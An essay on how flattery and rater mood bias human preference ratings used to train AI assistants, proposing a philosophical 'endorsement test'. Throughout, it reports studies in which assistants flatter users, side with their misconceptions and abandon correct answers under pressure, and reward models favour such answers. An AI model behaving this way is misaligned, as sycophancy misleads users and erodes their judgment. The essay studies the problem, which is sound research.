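# Reflective endorsement as a test for flattery and mood in human ratings

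## How flattery and mood enter ratings of AI answers

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on ratings from people, who either score one answer or choose between two. Some raters are paid, and others are ordinary users giving feedback. Ratings let developers teach a system things that are hard to write down as rules, such as what counts as a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. But ratings also reflect whatever else influenced the rater at that moment. An answer that praises the rater may earn a higher score for the praise, and a tired rater may choose differently from a rested one. Some of these influences look like faults in the data, while others look like part of what makes an answer good. One proposal for telling them apart, the endorsement test, is to check whether the rater would stand by the rating after learning how it arose.

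### From a rating to a trained assistant

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters rank alternative answers, the developer combines different raters' rankings, the developer trains a reward model on the combined rankings, and the reward model guides further training of the assistant. The reward model is itself an AI model that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, which should be high when people would tend to favour the answer.

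Suppose a user pastes in a job application letter and asks whether it is ready to send. Answer A points out that the second paragraph repeats the first and that the letter never mentions the job's main requirement. Answer B calls the letter warm and compelling and proposes a stronger last line. Sixty raters out of a hundred choose B. Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons:

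P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. To match the 60% in the example, B has to score about 0.41 higher than A, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying far from the model it started as. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the ideal case, in which training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(Δr/λ), where Δr is the gap in scores and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant originally gave A and B equally often, and λ is 0.25, the odds of B rise to about five to one. A 60% preference among raters thus produces an assistant that gives the flattering answer about five times in six. Real training never reaches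 this ideal exactly, but it shifts the assistant's answers in the same direction, even for letters that no rater saw. This happens because a reward model has to score new answers by the features they share with old ones, so if the popular answers have praise in common, new answers that contain praise score higher.

Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. The ratings matter just as much there. In either case, the record shows which answer people chose but not why. The sixty people who picked B may have done so because its last line was better or because the praise was pleasant to read.

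### Feelings about the answer and feelings from elsewhere

An affective influence is any effect on a rating that works through how the rater feels. Psychologists use "affect" as the general word for feeling good or bad. Emotions are intense and about something in particular, while moods are milder, last longer and don't have to be about anything.

*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes integral affect, which comes from the thing being decided about, from incidental affect, which comes from something else. In its example, someone is walking through a park on a sunny day, eating a favourite ice cream, when a charity worker shows them a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. Their pity for the child is integral. Their good cheer from the sun and the ice cream is incidental, but it may well change how much they donate. For someone rating an AI answer,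 amusement at a joke in the answer is integral, while irritation left over from a dull previous task is incidental.

Raters can find it hard to tell the effects of flattery and mood apart, because people often judge a thing by how they feel at the time, even when the feeling has another cause. Västfjäll and colleagues cite experiments in which finding a coin in a copying machine, or hearing that a favourite football team had won, shifted people's ratings of their lives as a whole. They also describe other ways that feelings affect judgment. Feelings can direct attention, so that a cheerful rater notices an answer's strengths. They can change how much effort a person puts in, which might affect whether a rater checks a claim at all. They also let people compare unlike things on a common scale, which is roughly what a rater needs to do when one answer is kinder and the other more thorough.

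The pleasure of flattery is integral, because it comes entirely from the answer, as when a user reads that their letter is compelling. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than is warranted, therefore works through the same kind of feeling as a good joke does.

### What a rating is a rating of

Whether a feeling spoils a rating depends on what the rating is for. If a rater compares two pieces of code and one crashes when the user enters nothing, the crash doesn't depend on the rater's opinion. The rating is evidence of a quality the code already has, and feelings count on the same terms as any other evidence. An experienced programmer's unease about a function may be a fairly good sign of a bug, but their pleasure at a compliment is not evidence about the code. A developer who doubts either reaction can check it by running the code.

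A joke is different, because it would be odd to call it very funny if no suitable audience would ever laugh at it. Similarly, a condolence note that no bereaved reader finds comforting is not a comforting note. On what can be called the constitutive view, being funny or comforting consists in being approved of by suitable people in suitable conditions. Philosophers call such qualities response-dependent.

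Coyne draws a distinction close to this one. On Coyne's evidence model, ratings give developers reasons to believe something, such as that an answer is harmful. On the authority model, a representative group of raters acts as a "mini-legislature", and its choices bind developers because of who the raters are. The authority model differs somewhat from the constitutive view, because a legislature with the right to decide can still decide badly. On the constitutive view, comfort just is what suitable readers feel in suitable conditions, so those readers cannot all be mistaken about it. Coyne also describes an extension model, on which raters only apply the developers' own judgment to new cases. The clearest example is OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they screened raters by how well they agreed with the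 researchers' own choices.

Most real comparisons mix matters of fact, such as whether the second paragraph of the letter repeats the first, with matters that depend largely on how an answer strikes people, such as whether the reply is encouraging. Coyne notes that raters told to look for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers have no way of knowing whether to report company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words, and recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions. That would help, because a developer could then try to keep feeling out of the factual scores.

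Feelings cannot be kept out of all ratings. Comfort is a feeling, so raters who are told to put their feelings aside have no basis for scoring how comforting a note is. At best they can guess what somebody else would feel, and the score would still depend on a feeling.

The constitutive view needs a way to sort influences, but the source of a feeling does not settle whether it belongs in the rating. A rule that kept integral affect and discarded incidental affect would keep the effect of flattery, which is the influence that worries people. It would also discard a reader's grief when they rate a condolence note, because the grief comes from the death and was there before they opened the envelope. Yet a grieving reader is among the most suitable judges of such a note. The constitutive view must therefore rely on the phrase "suitable conditions" to decide which feelings belong, and by itself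 it does not specify which conditions are suitable. On the evidence view, a developer could at least test a feeling against the facts, but on the constitutive view there are no further facts to test it against. The endorsement test tries to fill this gap by asking the rater whether the feeling belongs.

### How much flattery moves ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did the early work on flattery in ratings, using systems that are now several generations old. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from human comparisons that Anthropic had used for training, and had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. A statistical model they fitted to these features correctly predicted the human choice for 71.3% of the pairs they had held back, about as good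 as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

This is evidence about agreement, and only indirectly about feeling. People may choose an answer that agrees with their beliefs because agreement is pleasant, or because those beliefs make the answer look correct. A further experiment by Sharma and colleagues has a similar gap. They wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, for example that the sun looks yellow from space, and paired a persuasive answer that backs the user with one that corrects the user and explains why. Crowd workers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.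 The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest ones. The crowd workers, however, were judging somebody else's misconception, so the sycophantic answers misled them with a convincing falsehood without flattering them.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closer to the case that matters because the people rating the answers were also the people the answers supported. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel, as the person an online community had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with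 a live system, which was set up to be sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the imagined-quarrel experiment that compared replies by tone and in the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic system's ability 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants also became more certain that they had been right, by about 25% in the live chats, and less willing to repair the relationship. Many described the sycophantic system as objective, fair or honest.

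In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Quality ratings depended on whether the reply took the participant's side, and tone had no significant effect. This suggests that a developer could remove all the gushing language and leave most of the problem in place. The experiments did not include replies that took neither side, because readers tended to interpret those as mild approval. They therefore cannot show how much of the difference in ratings came from participants' pleasure at being told they were right and how much from their displeasure at being told they were wrong.

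In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to adopt an "objective" persona that put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to be softly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth, the baseline, had no special instructions. To measure accuracy, they asked each version factual questions and then had a simulated user push repeatedly for a different answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions and then rated it on five-point scales.

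| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Respect rating, compared with objective | Satisfaction rating, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Softly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The most accurate version ranked last on respect and satisfaction, and people trusted it less than the baseline. All four versions scored 53 to 54% on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the instructions had changed how readily the model gave in to pressure without changing its knowledge. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the finished emails were of similar quality across versions.

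The table supports only limited conclusions. The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, and the question of a four-day week has no correct answer, so nobody in the study marked an assistant down for being right. Naveed and Fain also did not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the assistant disagreed. Participants reported less confidence in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, against 3.6% with the baseline. Losing confidence may have been unpleasant, but it may also have helped them. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly above the baseline, but the baseline already sided with users 72 to 80% of the time on tests of agreement, where an even-handed system would score 50%.

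Beyond some point, more praise may also lower an assistant's ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people read replies to work and personal conflicts, written at five levels from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive levels and fell as the praise became heavy, most visibly in conflicts at work. Over the same range, readers became much more likely to say that the assistant was just telling them what they wanted to hear. In conflicts about personal relationships, however, perceived warmth rose again at the most effusive level. These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding. Participants in both studies marked down criticism, but Yu and Rau's readers also marked down flattery once they could see it, whereas many of Cheng and colleagues' participants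 mistook it for objectivity. The flattery most likely to influence a reward model is therefore the kind that raters do not recognise.

None of these studies tracked what raters felt as they chose. Cheng and colleagues' explanation, that raters score supportive answers highly because those answers please them, is reasonable but remains an inference.

### Whether moods average out

Developers can look for traces of flattery in the text of an answer, but a rater's mood leaves none there. People usually argue that mood doesn't matter because some raters are gloomy and others cheerful, so the differences cancel over many thousands of ratings.

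Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that they need not cancel. They let a rater's preference depend on a state s, meaning the rater's current condition of feeling, attention and self-control. Write pₛ(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x. What reaches the reward model is the average over the states in which raters actually worked:

p̄(y ≻ y′ | x) = Eₛ[pₛ(y ≻ y′ | x)]

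If states scatter evenly around a typical condition and their effects balance, the average matches the typical preference and the reassurance is correct. But a state that is common for months and pushes choices the same way each time shifts the average, and collecting more ratings under the same conditions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

Let p₀ be the preference without any disturbance, f the share of ratings made in a disturbed state, and δ the amount by which that state shifts the preference. The average preference is then p̄ = p₀ + fδ. If a fifth of ratings are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, an even split of 0.50 becomes 0.53, and the gap in reward is about 0.12. With the same penalty as in the job letter example, even this small gap would move the ideal assistant from giving the favoured answer half the time to giving it about 62% of the time.

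The shift remains even if every rating is independent, provided the pushes are in the same direction. Shared working conditions also reduce the amount of independent information in the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters, working in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much independent information as 48. Checking whether raters agree, a common form of quality control, would not expose the problem, because people under the same strain may agree very well.

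Paid raters may come to preference work from reviewing violent or abusive material, or may encounter distressing prompts in the preference work itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that such raters would favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation and postpone practical advice. If so, raters' bad moods would make assistants more sycophantic, even where no answer had flattered the rater.

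No measured effect supports this hypothesis, and the values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. The evidence that such work wears people down comes mostly from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare AI answers. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. The most direct check would test whether a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with hours of exposure to distressing material, but this requires individual raters' records, which are proprietary.

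## The endorsement test and what exactly is endorsed

Suppose a writer asks an assistant for feedback on a short story. The assistant tells the writer they have a rare gift for dialogue, then recommends cutting the first page. The writer rates the feedback 6 out of 7, but would have rated it 4 without the compliment. Under the endorsement test, the compliment's effect is legitimate if the writer would stand by the 6 after learning that the compliment added two points, and corrupting if not.

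### Stating the test

The test has five variables. The rater R, the rating y and the influence i are, in this example, the writer, the 6 and the compliment. K is the information that somebody gives the rater about the influence, and C is the set of conditions under which the rater thinks it over. Put exactly:

*The influence i on the rating y is legitimate if R, knowing K and reflecting under C, would stand by y. Otherwise i is corrupting.*

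To stand by a rating, in the simplest sense, is to leave it as it is when free to change it.

The result depends heavily on K. Most people already know that compliments can affect ratings, and probably assume that this happens to others, so K should be specific enough for the rater to act on, such as "The compliment raised your score by about two points, by putting you in a good mood before you read the advice." K should also be true, because a rater told about an influence that had no effect may lower a score that was already right. And it should cover only how the rating arose. If a developer also mentions that the review misread the story's ending, and the score then drops, nobody can tell which piece of information lowered it.

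The conditions of reflection, C, are harder to specify. They have to include some time and a clear head, because a paid rater with ten seconds left for the task can't reflect enough to endorse a rating. They should not require the rater to be perfectly informed and perfectly rational, because the endorsement test would then measure the developer's idea of a good rater. The philosopher John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) rejects a similar idealization in the theory of self-government. If the standard is what a person has objectively good reason to want, regardless of what they actually know or care about, the verdict no longer depends on any real person's judgment. C also should not require raters to put their feelings aside, because they need those feelings to score qualities such as comfort.

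The test is also usually hypothetical, because raters seldom learn what influenced them. In a later paper, *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) concedes that hypothetical conditions of this kind are a known source of trouble, because irrelevant accidents can change what a person would do in the imagined situation. The writer might lower the score if a friend explained the compliment's effect, but refuse to change it if the company did. A usable version of the test has to specify who explains the effect and when.

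### Where the idea comes from

The main ideas behind the test come from philosophical theories of autonomy, which means acting on desires and values that are in some sense one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes a person's general autonomy from their autonomy relative to a single trait or motive. Addicted smokers, for example, may run their own lives in general but be unable to control their smoking. The endorsement test needs only the narrower notion, since it concerns one influence on one rating.

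In a 1971 paper on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a first-order desire. He cared most about second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular first-order desire to move you to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand patients, but doesn't want to take the drug, has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition.

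Frankfurt then compared three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving, so the force behind the action is in an important sense not the addict's own. The willing addict is delighted with the craving and, according to Frankfurt, takes the drug freely, even though the craving would have made the addict take it anyway. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire to act on. Raters differ in similar ways over praise. One would be sorry to learn that a compliment had raised a score by two points, and another would be happy about it. But most raters have no view on what influenced them, because they don't know that the compliment had any effect. A test of their existing attitudes would therefore find nothing, which is why the endorsement test concerns what they would decide once they knew.

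Frankfurt's followers say that autonomous people "identify with" the desires they act on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this might mean only acknowledging a desire as part of oneself, or it might mean approving of it. Acknowledgment is too weak, because people can acknowledge an addiction or a habit that others imposed on them, but approval seems too strong, because people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. The same ambiguity could spoil an endorsement test. A writer who laughs and says "yes, I'm a sucker for compliments" has acknowledged the influence, and may still think the score should be 4. The question to the writer therefore has to be about the score, because admitting the influence doesn't show whether the writer endorses the score.

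Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, applied the idea to influences, which brings it closer to ratings. He held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and make those influences their own. He also required procedural independence, which means that nothing may influence people so as to make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). For ratings, this means that the influence under examination must not itself produce the endorsement. If the writer approves of the compliment only because it is still making them feel wonderful, the approval doesn't count.

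Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people actually identify with their motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Dworkin's 1988 account requires only that people be able to change their preferences in light of reflection that nobody has forced on them. That would be a much weaker test for ratings. A writer who never thought about the compliment would pass if they could have lowered the score after thinking about it and objecting, so most unnoticed flattery would pass.

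The closest precedent for the endorsement test is Robert Young's 1980 article on upbringing, *Autonomy and Socialization*. In the passage that Christman quotes, people display autonomy if, once they become conscious of the processes that socialised them, they can either get free of desires they would prefer not to have or identify with motives they had not recognised before. Christman sums this up as identification that survives awareness of how the desire came about. The endorsement test is very nearly the same idea, applied to a compliment and a score instead of an upbringing and a desire. Young also wanted people to have a real possibility of getting free, which the test leaves out. A writer who disapproves of the compliment's effect and tries but fails to discount it knows how the rating arose but still can't control it.

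Christman's own account shifts attention from the desire to its history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions under which, for Christman, a person is autonomous relative to a desire. In plainer words, they are:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. The lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of something that inhibits self-reflection.
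3. The self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The condition about resistance is fairly easy to meet, because the person doesn't have to approve of how the desire developed. The writer would meet it if they would have let the compliment keep making them more favourable to the advice, even after noticing this effect halfway through the review. The condition about inhibited reflection excludes people who fail to resist because something has impaired their ability to examine themselves. Hypnosis would be a clear case, and extreme tiredness might be another for paid raters. Christman uses "minimal rationality" to mean roughly that the person's beliefs contain no obvious contradictions and that their preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Mele reports that Christman, in correspondence, wanted the requirement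 to cover the person's present state as well as their reflection on the past. The present state matters a good deal for ratings, because disclosure usually comes after the rater has chosen. The ban on self-deception matters most for raters who knowingly seek out flattery.

In 1991 Christman wrote mainly about preferences and left open whether the account extended to beliefs. By 1993 Christman thought the focus on desires was too narrow and hoped the model would also cover values, character traits and many other states of mind. An endorsement test for ratings needs an extension of this kind, because a score for a story review is partly a preference, perhaps for a certain tone, and partly a belief that the advice is sound.

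### The rating, the process and the policy

Young asked whether a desire survives awareness of its causes, while Christman asked whether the person would have resisted those causes. The two questions can have different answers. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hated the techniques of a crotchety old teacher. This pianist might well have resisted the lessons if they had understood at the time what was going on. If so, Christman's condition implies that they are not autonomous relative to their love of playing, even if they now value it more than almost anything else. Christman lists this among the problems that the account still faces.

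By contrast, the endorsement test stated above concerns the rating, so the pianist's counterpart, a rater who stands by the score but dislikes how it came about, passes. To judge whether that result is right, we need to separate the rater's attitude to the score from their attitude to the process. After disclosure, the writer may or may not keep the 6, and may or may not approve of the process, in which a compliment gave pleasure and the pleasure raised the score. The table gives one way each combination could arise. Its last two columns show the scores the informed writer would now give the review as it stands and without the compliment.

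| Stands by the 6 | Approves of the process | The writer's thinking | Score now | Score now without the compliment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A review should make a beginner want to write the next draft, and the compliment did that. | 6 | 4 |
| Yes | No | The compliment shouldn't count, but cutting the first page turns out to be excellent advice. | 6 | 6 |
| No | Yes | Encouragement should count, but the review also misread the ending. | 4 | 2 |
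| No | No | The compliment shouldn't count, and the advice is only fair. | 4 | 4 |

Defenders of the test have in mind a writer who approves of the process and keeps the score, and they want to catch one who rejects both. The test runs into trouble when a writer approves of the process but rejects the score, or keeps the score but rejects the process.

A writer who keeps the 6 because the advice is excellent has not endorsed the compliment's effect. The compliment added two points on the first reading. By the second, the writer has seen how much better the story is without its first page and gives those points for the advice instead, so the first score matched the second only by luck. Because the rating survives disclosure, the compliment passes the test as stated, even though the writer thinks it should have counted for nothing. If the developer now treats the compliment as legitimate and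 trains on other reviews in which compliments raised scores, the next writer may get the compliment without the excellent advice.

The opposite mistake occurs with the writer who noticed the misreading. This writer thinks encouragement is a good reason to rate a review more highly, and would still give it two points. But the score falls to 4 because rereading turned up an unrelated fault, so the compliment fails the test as stated. K contained nothing about the ending, but giving people a reason to look again can bring other things to their attention.

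In both cases, the difference between the last two columns gives the right answer. An informed writer who scores the review 6 with the compliment and 4 without it is still giving the compliment two points, as is one who scores it 4 and 2. A writer whose two scores are equal gives it none. A better test is therefore to ask whether the rater would stand by *the difference that the influence made*. This is harder to answer, because the writer has to imagine a review they never saw, but it separates the effect of the compliment from the quality of the advice.

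Even this version doesn't fully capture approval of a process. Somebody might think encouragement deserves two points and still resent an assistant that gives everyone the same compliment. The pianist's complaint is likewise about the teaching, not the playing. It may be a serious objection to how the company treats its users, but it isn't a reason to change the score.

A rater might also endorse a standing policy of letting certain kinds of influence count. *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes Michael Bratman's account of self-government as emphasising how far people's motives conform to their policies. In Mele's example, a sprinter has decided to ignore any shout at the starting line unless she can see that her path is blocked, because spectators have played pranks in the past. A shout gives her a brief, weak desire not to start, and she runs anyway. Mele thinks this desire doesn't threaten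 her autonomy in running, because her policy is already not to act on desires of that kind. A rater could adopt a similar policy towards compliments, or a policy of welcoming them in feedback on early drafts and ignoring them when a story is about to go to an editor.

People can approve of a single instance without wanting the policy. Perhaps the writer was about to give up on fiction that evening, and the compliment came at a good moment. They may keep the 6 and be glad of how the compliment affected them, but not want every review to earn points that way. Whatever the writer meant by the rating, the developer uses it as if it expressed a policy, because training on one 6 for a flattering review slightly raises the predicted scores of other flattering reviews, including those that other writers will receive on ordinary evenings.

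However, a person's policy doesn't always reflect what they really want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that people can govern themselves while abandoning earlier plans, or even the values behind those plans. A writer who normally ignores compliments but makes an exception for one may have discovered that the policy was too strict, and hasn't necessarily lost control of the rating.

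At least one AI company already applies a similar standard to how people use its assistant, though not to ratings. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave and which it also uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* says the acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case simply supplying it is fine. The situation is different if that person has said they want to improve their own programming. The user here endorses a way of relying on Claude, which is more like a policy than a single score.

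A separate passage in the constitution, on manipulation, is closer to a test of whether someone approves of a process. Anthropic calls it a red flag if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way that it expects would upset them if they found out. Anthropic offers this rule as a heuristic, not a definition, and the pianist example shows why being upset is not the same as withdrawing a judgment. Anthropic also doesn't let endorsement settle every case. It makes an exception where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in the person's interest, which might cover a user who would enthusiastically endorse the dependence. Claude usually has to predict what the user would endorse, whereas a developer who collects ratings could, in principle, ask.

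### How much of the effect a rater withdraws

Standing by a rating need not be all or nothing. Suppose the writer, on learning about the compliment, lowers the score from 6 to 5. Let a be the rating with the influence, b the rating there would have been without it, and d the rating after disclosure. The share of the effect that the rater has withdrawn is then:

W = (a − d) / (a − b)

Here W = (6 − 5) / (6 − 4) = 0.5, so the writer has withdrawn half the effect. W would be 1 (full withdrawal) if the rating fell to 4, and 0 (no withdrawal) if it stayed at 6. If the writer is annoyed and drops the rating to 3, W is 1.5. Any value above 1 is overcorrection, because the review is now rated lower than it would have been without the compliment. If the writer raises the rating to 7, W is negative.

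The formula works the same way for influences that lower a rating. If a bad mood took a score from 5 down to 3, and the rater raises it to 4 on hearing about the mood, the rater has again removed half the effect. W is undefined when the influence made no difference, because a − b is then zero, and it means little when the difference was tiny. If the compliment had added only a tenth of a point, a drop of half a point would give W = 5. A scale of whole numbers also limits the values W can take, because a rater whose score rose by one point cannot lower it by half a point.

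When raters choose between two answers, W can be calculated from percentages instead of scores. In the job application letter example, 60 out of 100 raters preferred the flattering answer. Suppose only 50 would have preferred it without the praise, and 54 still prefer it after disclosure. Then W = (60 − 54) / (60 − 50) = 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap between the two answers shrinks from 0.41 to 0.16. With the same training penalty as before, an ideal assistant that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the flattering one about 66% of the time instead of about 83%. Disclosure therefore removes 60% of the effect on raters but only a little over half of the effect on the assistant.

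W measures the change in the rating, not the reason for it. In the table of four writers, W is 0 for both of those who kept the 6 and 1 for both of those who dropped to 4, although in each pair one writer thinks the compliment should count and the other doesn't. A value of 0.5 is also ambiguous. The writer may believe that encouragement deserves one point instead of two, or may have tried to discount the compliment entirely and removed only half of its effect. A group average of 0.5 could also mean that half the raters gave up the whole effect and the rest gave up none of it. Nobody can observe both a and b for the same person reading the same review for the first time, so a developer would have to estimate them from different groups.

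### The argument for the test

Why should a rater's informed verdict settle whether an influence was legitimate? The case for the test rests on three premises:

1. For the kind of quality in question, the rater's own standards fix how good the answer is.
2. An influence corrupts a rating only by moving it away from those standards.
3. What the rater would stand by, when informed, reveals those standards.

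If all three are true, a rating that the informed rater would stand by agrees with the rater's standards and is uncorrupted. Because those standards determine how good the answer is, a rating that the rater would not stand by is an inaccurate measure of the answer's quality. The argument applies to the influence itself only if what the rater would stand by is the difference the influence made to the rating. Otherwise the compliment could pass the test just because the advice about the first page was excellent.

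The premise about the rater's own standards has support in the philosophy of autonomy. Christman replies to critics who want an objective list of illegitimate influences that, for any process they say destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously came to want their choices formed that way. For that person, the process is a means of getting what they want, and outsiders shouldn't override it. By the same reasoning, if the writer wants encouragement to affect how they rate feedback on their own stories, a developer shouldn't correct the writer.

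But this establishes only that the rating is the writer's own, and a rating can be someone's own and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful but is still the author of the killing. To conclude that the rating is also accurate, one has to add that there is nothing for the writer to be wrong about, which is the premise itself. Theories of autonomy therefore don't make the premise more plausible, and it has to be defended separately for each quality that a rating covers.

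Much of what a rater scores doesn't depend on the rater's standards. Whether the review misread the ending is a matter of fact, and the compliment contains a factual claim too. "You have a rare gift for dialogue" partly compares this writer with others, and the writer can't make it true by being happy with the 6. The person receiving praise therefore doesn't determine whether it is warranted, or whether it counts as sycophancy. At most, the writer's standards determine how encouraging the review was and how much encouragement should matter in feedback meant for them. A developer who wanted to use the endorsement test would have to collect separate scores for accuracy and encouragement, much as Coyne recommends for other reasons, and apply the test only to the encouragement score.

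It also matters whose standards a rating is meant to reflect. The premise is most plausible when someone rates a review of their own story, because they are speaking for themselves. A paid rater who scores the same review is judging on someone else's behalf. On Coyne's extension model, the relevant standards are the developer's, so a paid rater who stands by a score has revealed a personal taste that the developer never asked about. On the authority model, the standards belong to a representative group, and one rater's endorsement counts as one vote.

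Another difficulty is that many people probably have no exact standard. The writer might reasonably say that any score from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale would be fair for the whole review. The compliment then determines where in that range the score falls, and the writer can honestly endorse a 6, just as they could have endorsed a 4. Suppose a thousand writers are in the same position. Without compliments, their scores would be spread evenly between 4 and 6 and average 5. With compliments, they all give 6. The average rises by a full point, even though every rating is still within the range that the writer who gave it considers fair.

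This result also casts doubt on the premise that an influence corrupts only by moving a rating away from the rater's standards. If the premise applies to each rating separately, the thousand compliments corrupted nothing. Yet a reward model trained on those ratings, along with ratings of reviews without compliments, would learn to score a review one point higher for including a compliment, even if none of the writers thinks a compliment deserves a point.

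Two influences that cancel out cause similar trouble. Suppose a bad day takes two points off every score a writer gives, and a compliment adds two. A review that deserves a 6 by the writer's standards gets a 6 if it includes a compliment, so on the premise as it stands, the compliment has done no harm and has even corrected for the mood. An equally good review without a compliment gets a 4. When both reviews go into the reward model's training data, the comparison between them indicates a preference for flattery that the writer doesn't hold.

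An influence can corrupt a rating without changing it. A rater who is too tired to read may give every answer a 5. If one of those answers deserves a 5, the rating matches the rater's standards, but only by accident. It is not evidence of the answer's quality, because a much worse answer would have received the same score.

The premise holds in these cases if it applies to patterns of ratings instead of single ones. An influence then corrupts a set of ratings when it changes how they vary between answers in a way the raters' standards don't support. The tired rater's 5s are corrupted because they don't vary when they should, and the ratings swayed by compliments are corrupted because they differ in ways nobody endorses. Flattery may also wrong a rater without changing any rating, for instance by treating them as easy to manage, but the premise is only about what makes a rating unreliable.

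Once the premise is repaired in this way, the policy becomes the most important thing a rater might endorse. Asking the writer "Do you stand by your 6?" can't show whether the pattern is acceptable, because each of the thousand writers would say yes. A better question is "Should a review with a compliment like this one score two points higher than an equally good review without it?" A writer who thinks it over and says yes has endorsed what the reward model will learn from their rating, at least for feedback to themselves. The argument's remaining premise still requires that this answer reveal the writer's standards, which it wouldn't do if years of compliments had taught the writer to give it.

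## Informed consent as a model for the test

Asking a writer whether a compliment should count towards a score is a little like asking a patient whether a surgeon may operate. The answer is useful only if the person has enough information, understands it and feels free to say no. Informed consent is the obvious model for the endorsement test because philosophers and lawyers have worked out these conditions for medicine in great detail. But it is a better guide to how a developer should ask than to what the developer can conclude from a yes.

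### The elements of consent, applied to a rater

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent in the relevant sense is one person's consent to another person's doing something to them, under a certain description. Dougherty, in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), calls consent valid when it releases the other person from a duty. He reports a common view in bioethics that, for consent to be valid, the person must be competent to decide, decide voluntarily, receive certain information, understand it, and actually consent.

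This structure fits flattery better than mood. A company can ask permission for an assistant's compliments because it built the assistant and could have built it differently, but no one is responsible for a sunny day. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, remarks that someone may want sunshine, but it seems a category mistake even to ask whether they consented to it. A rater could therefore endorse the effect of good weather on a rating without being able to consent to it. Consent might apply to some causes of tiredness, since a rater can consent to a ten-hour shift but not to a bad night's sleep.

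Consent is valid only if the person is competent when giving it. In one of Dougherty's cases, a physician gives an anxious patient a sedative that also makes people think less clearly and worry less about risks, and the patient then agrees to an operation. The agreement is invalid because the physician weakened the capacity it depended on. A company that makes raters work to exhaustion and then asks them to confirm their scores has a similar problem.

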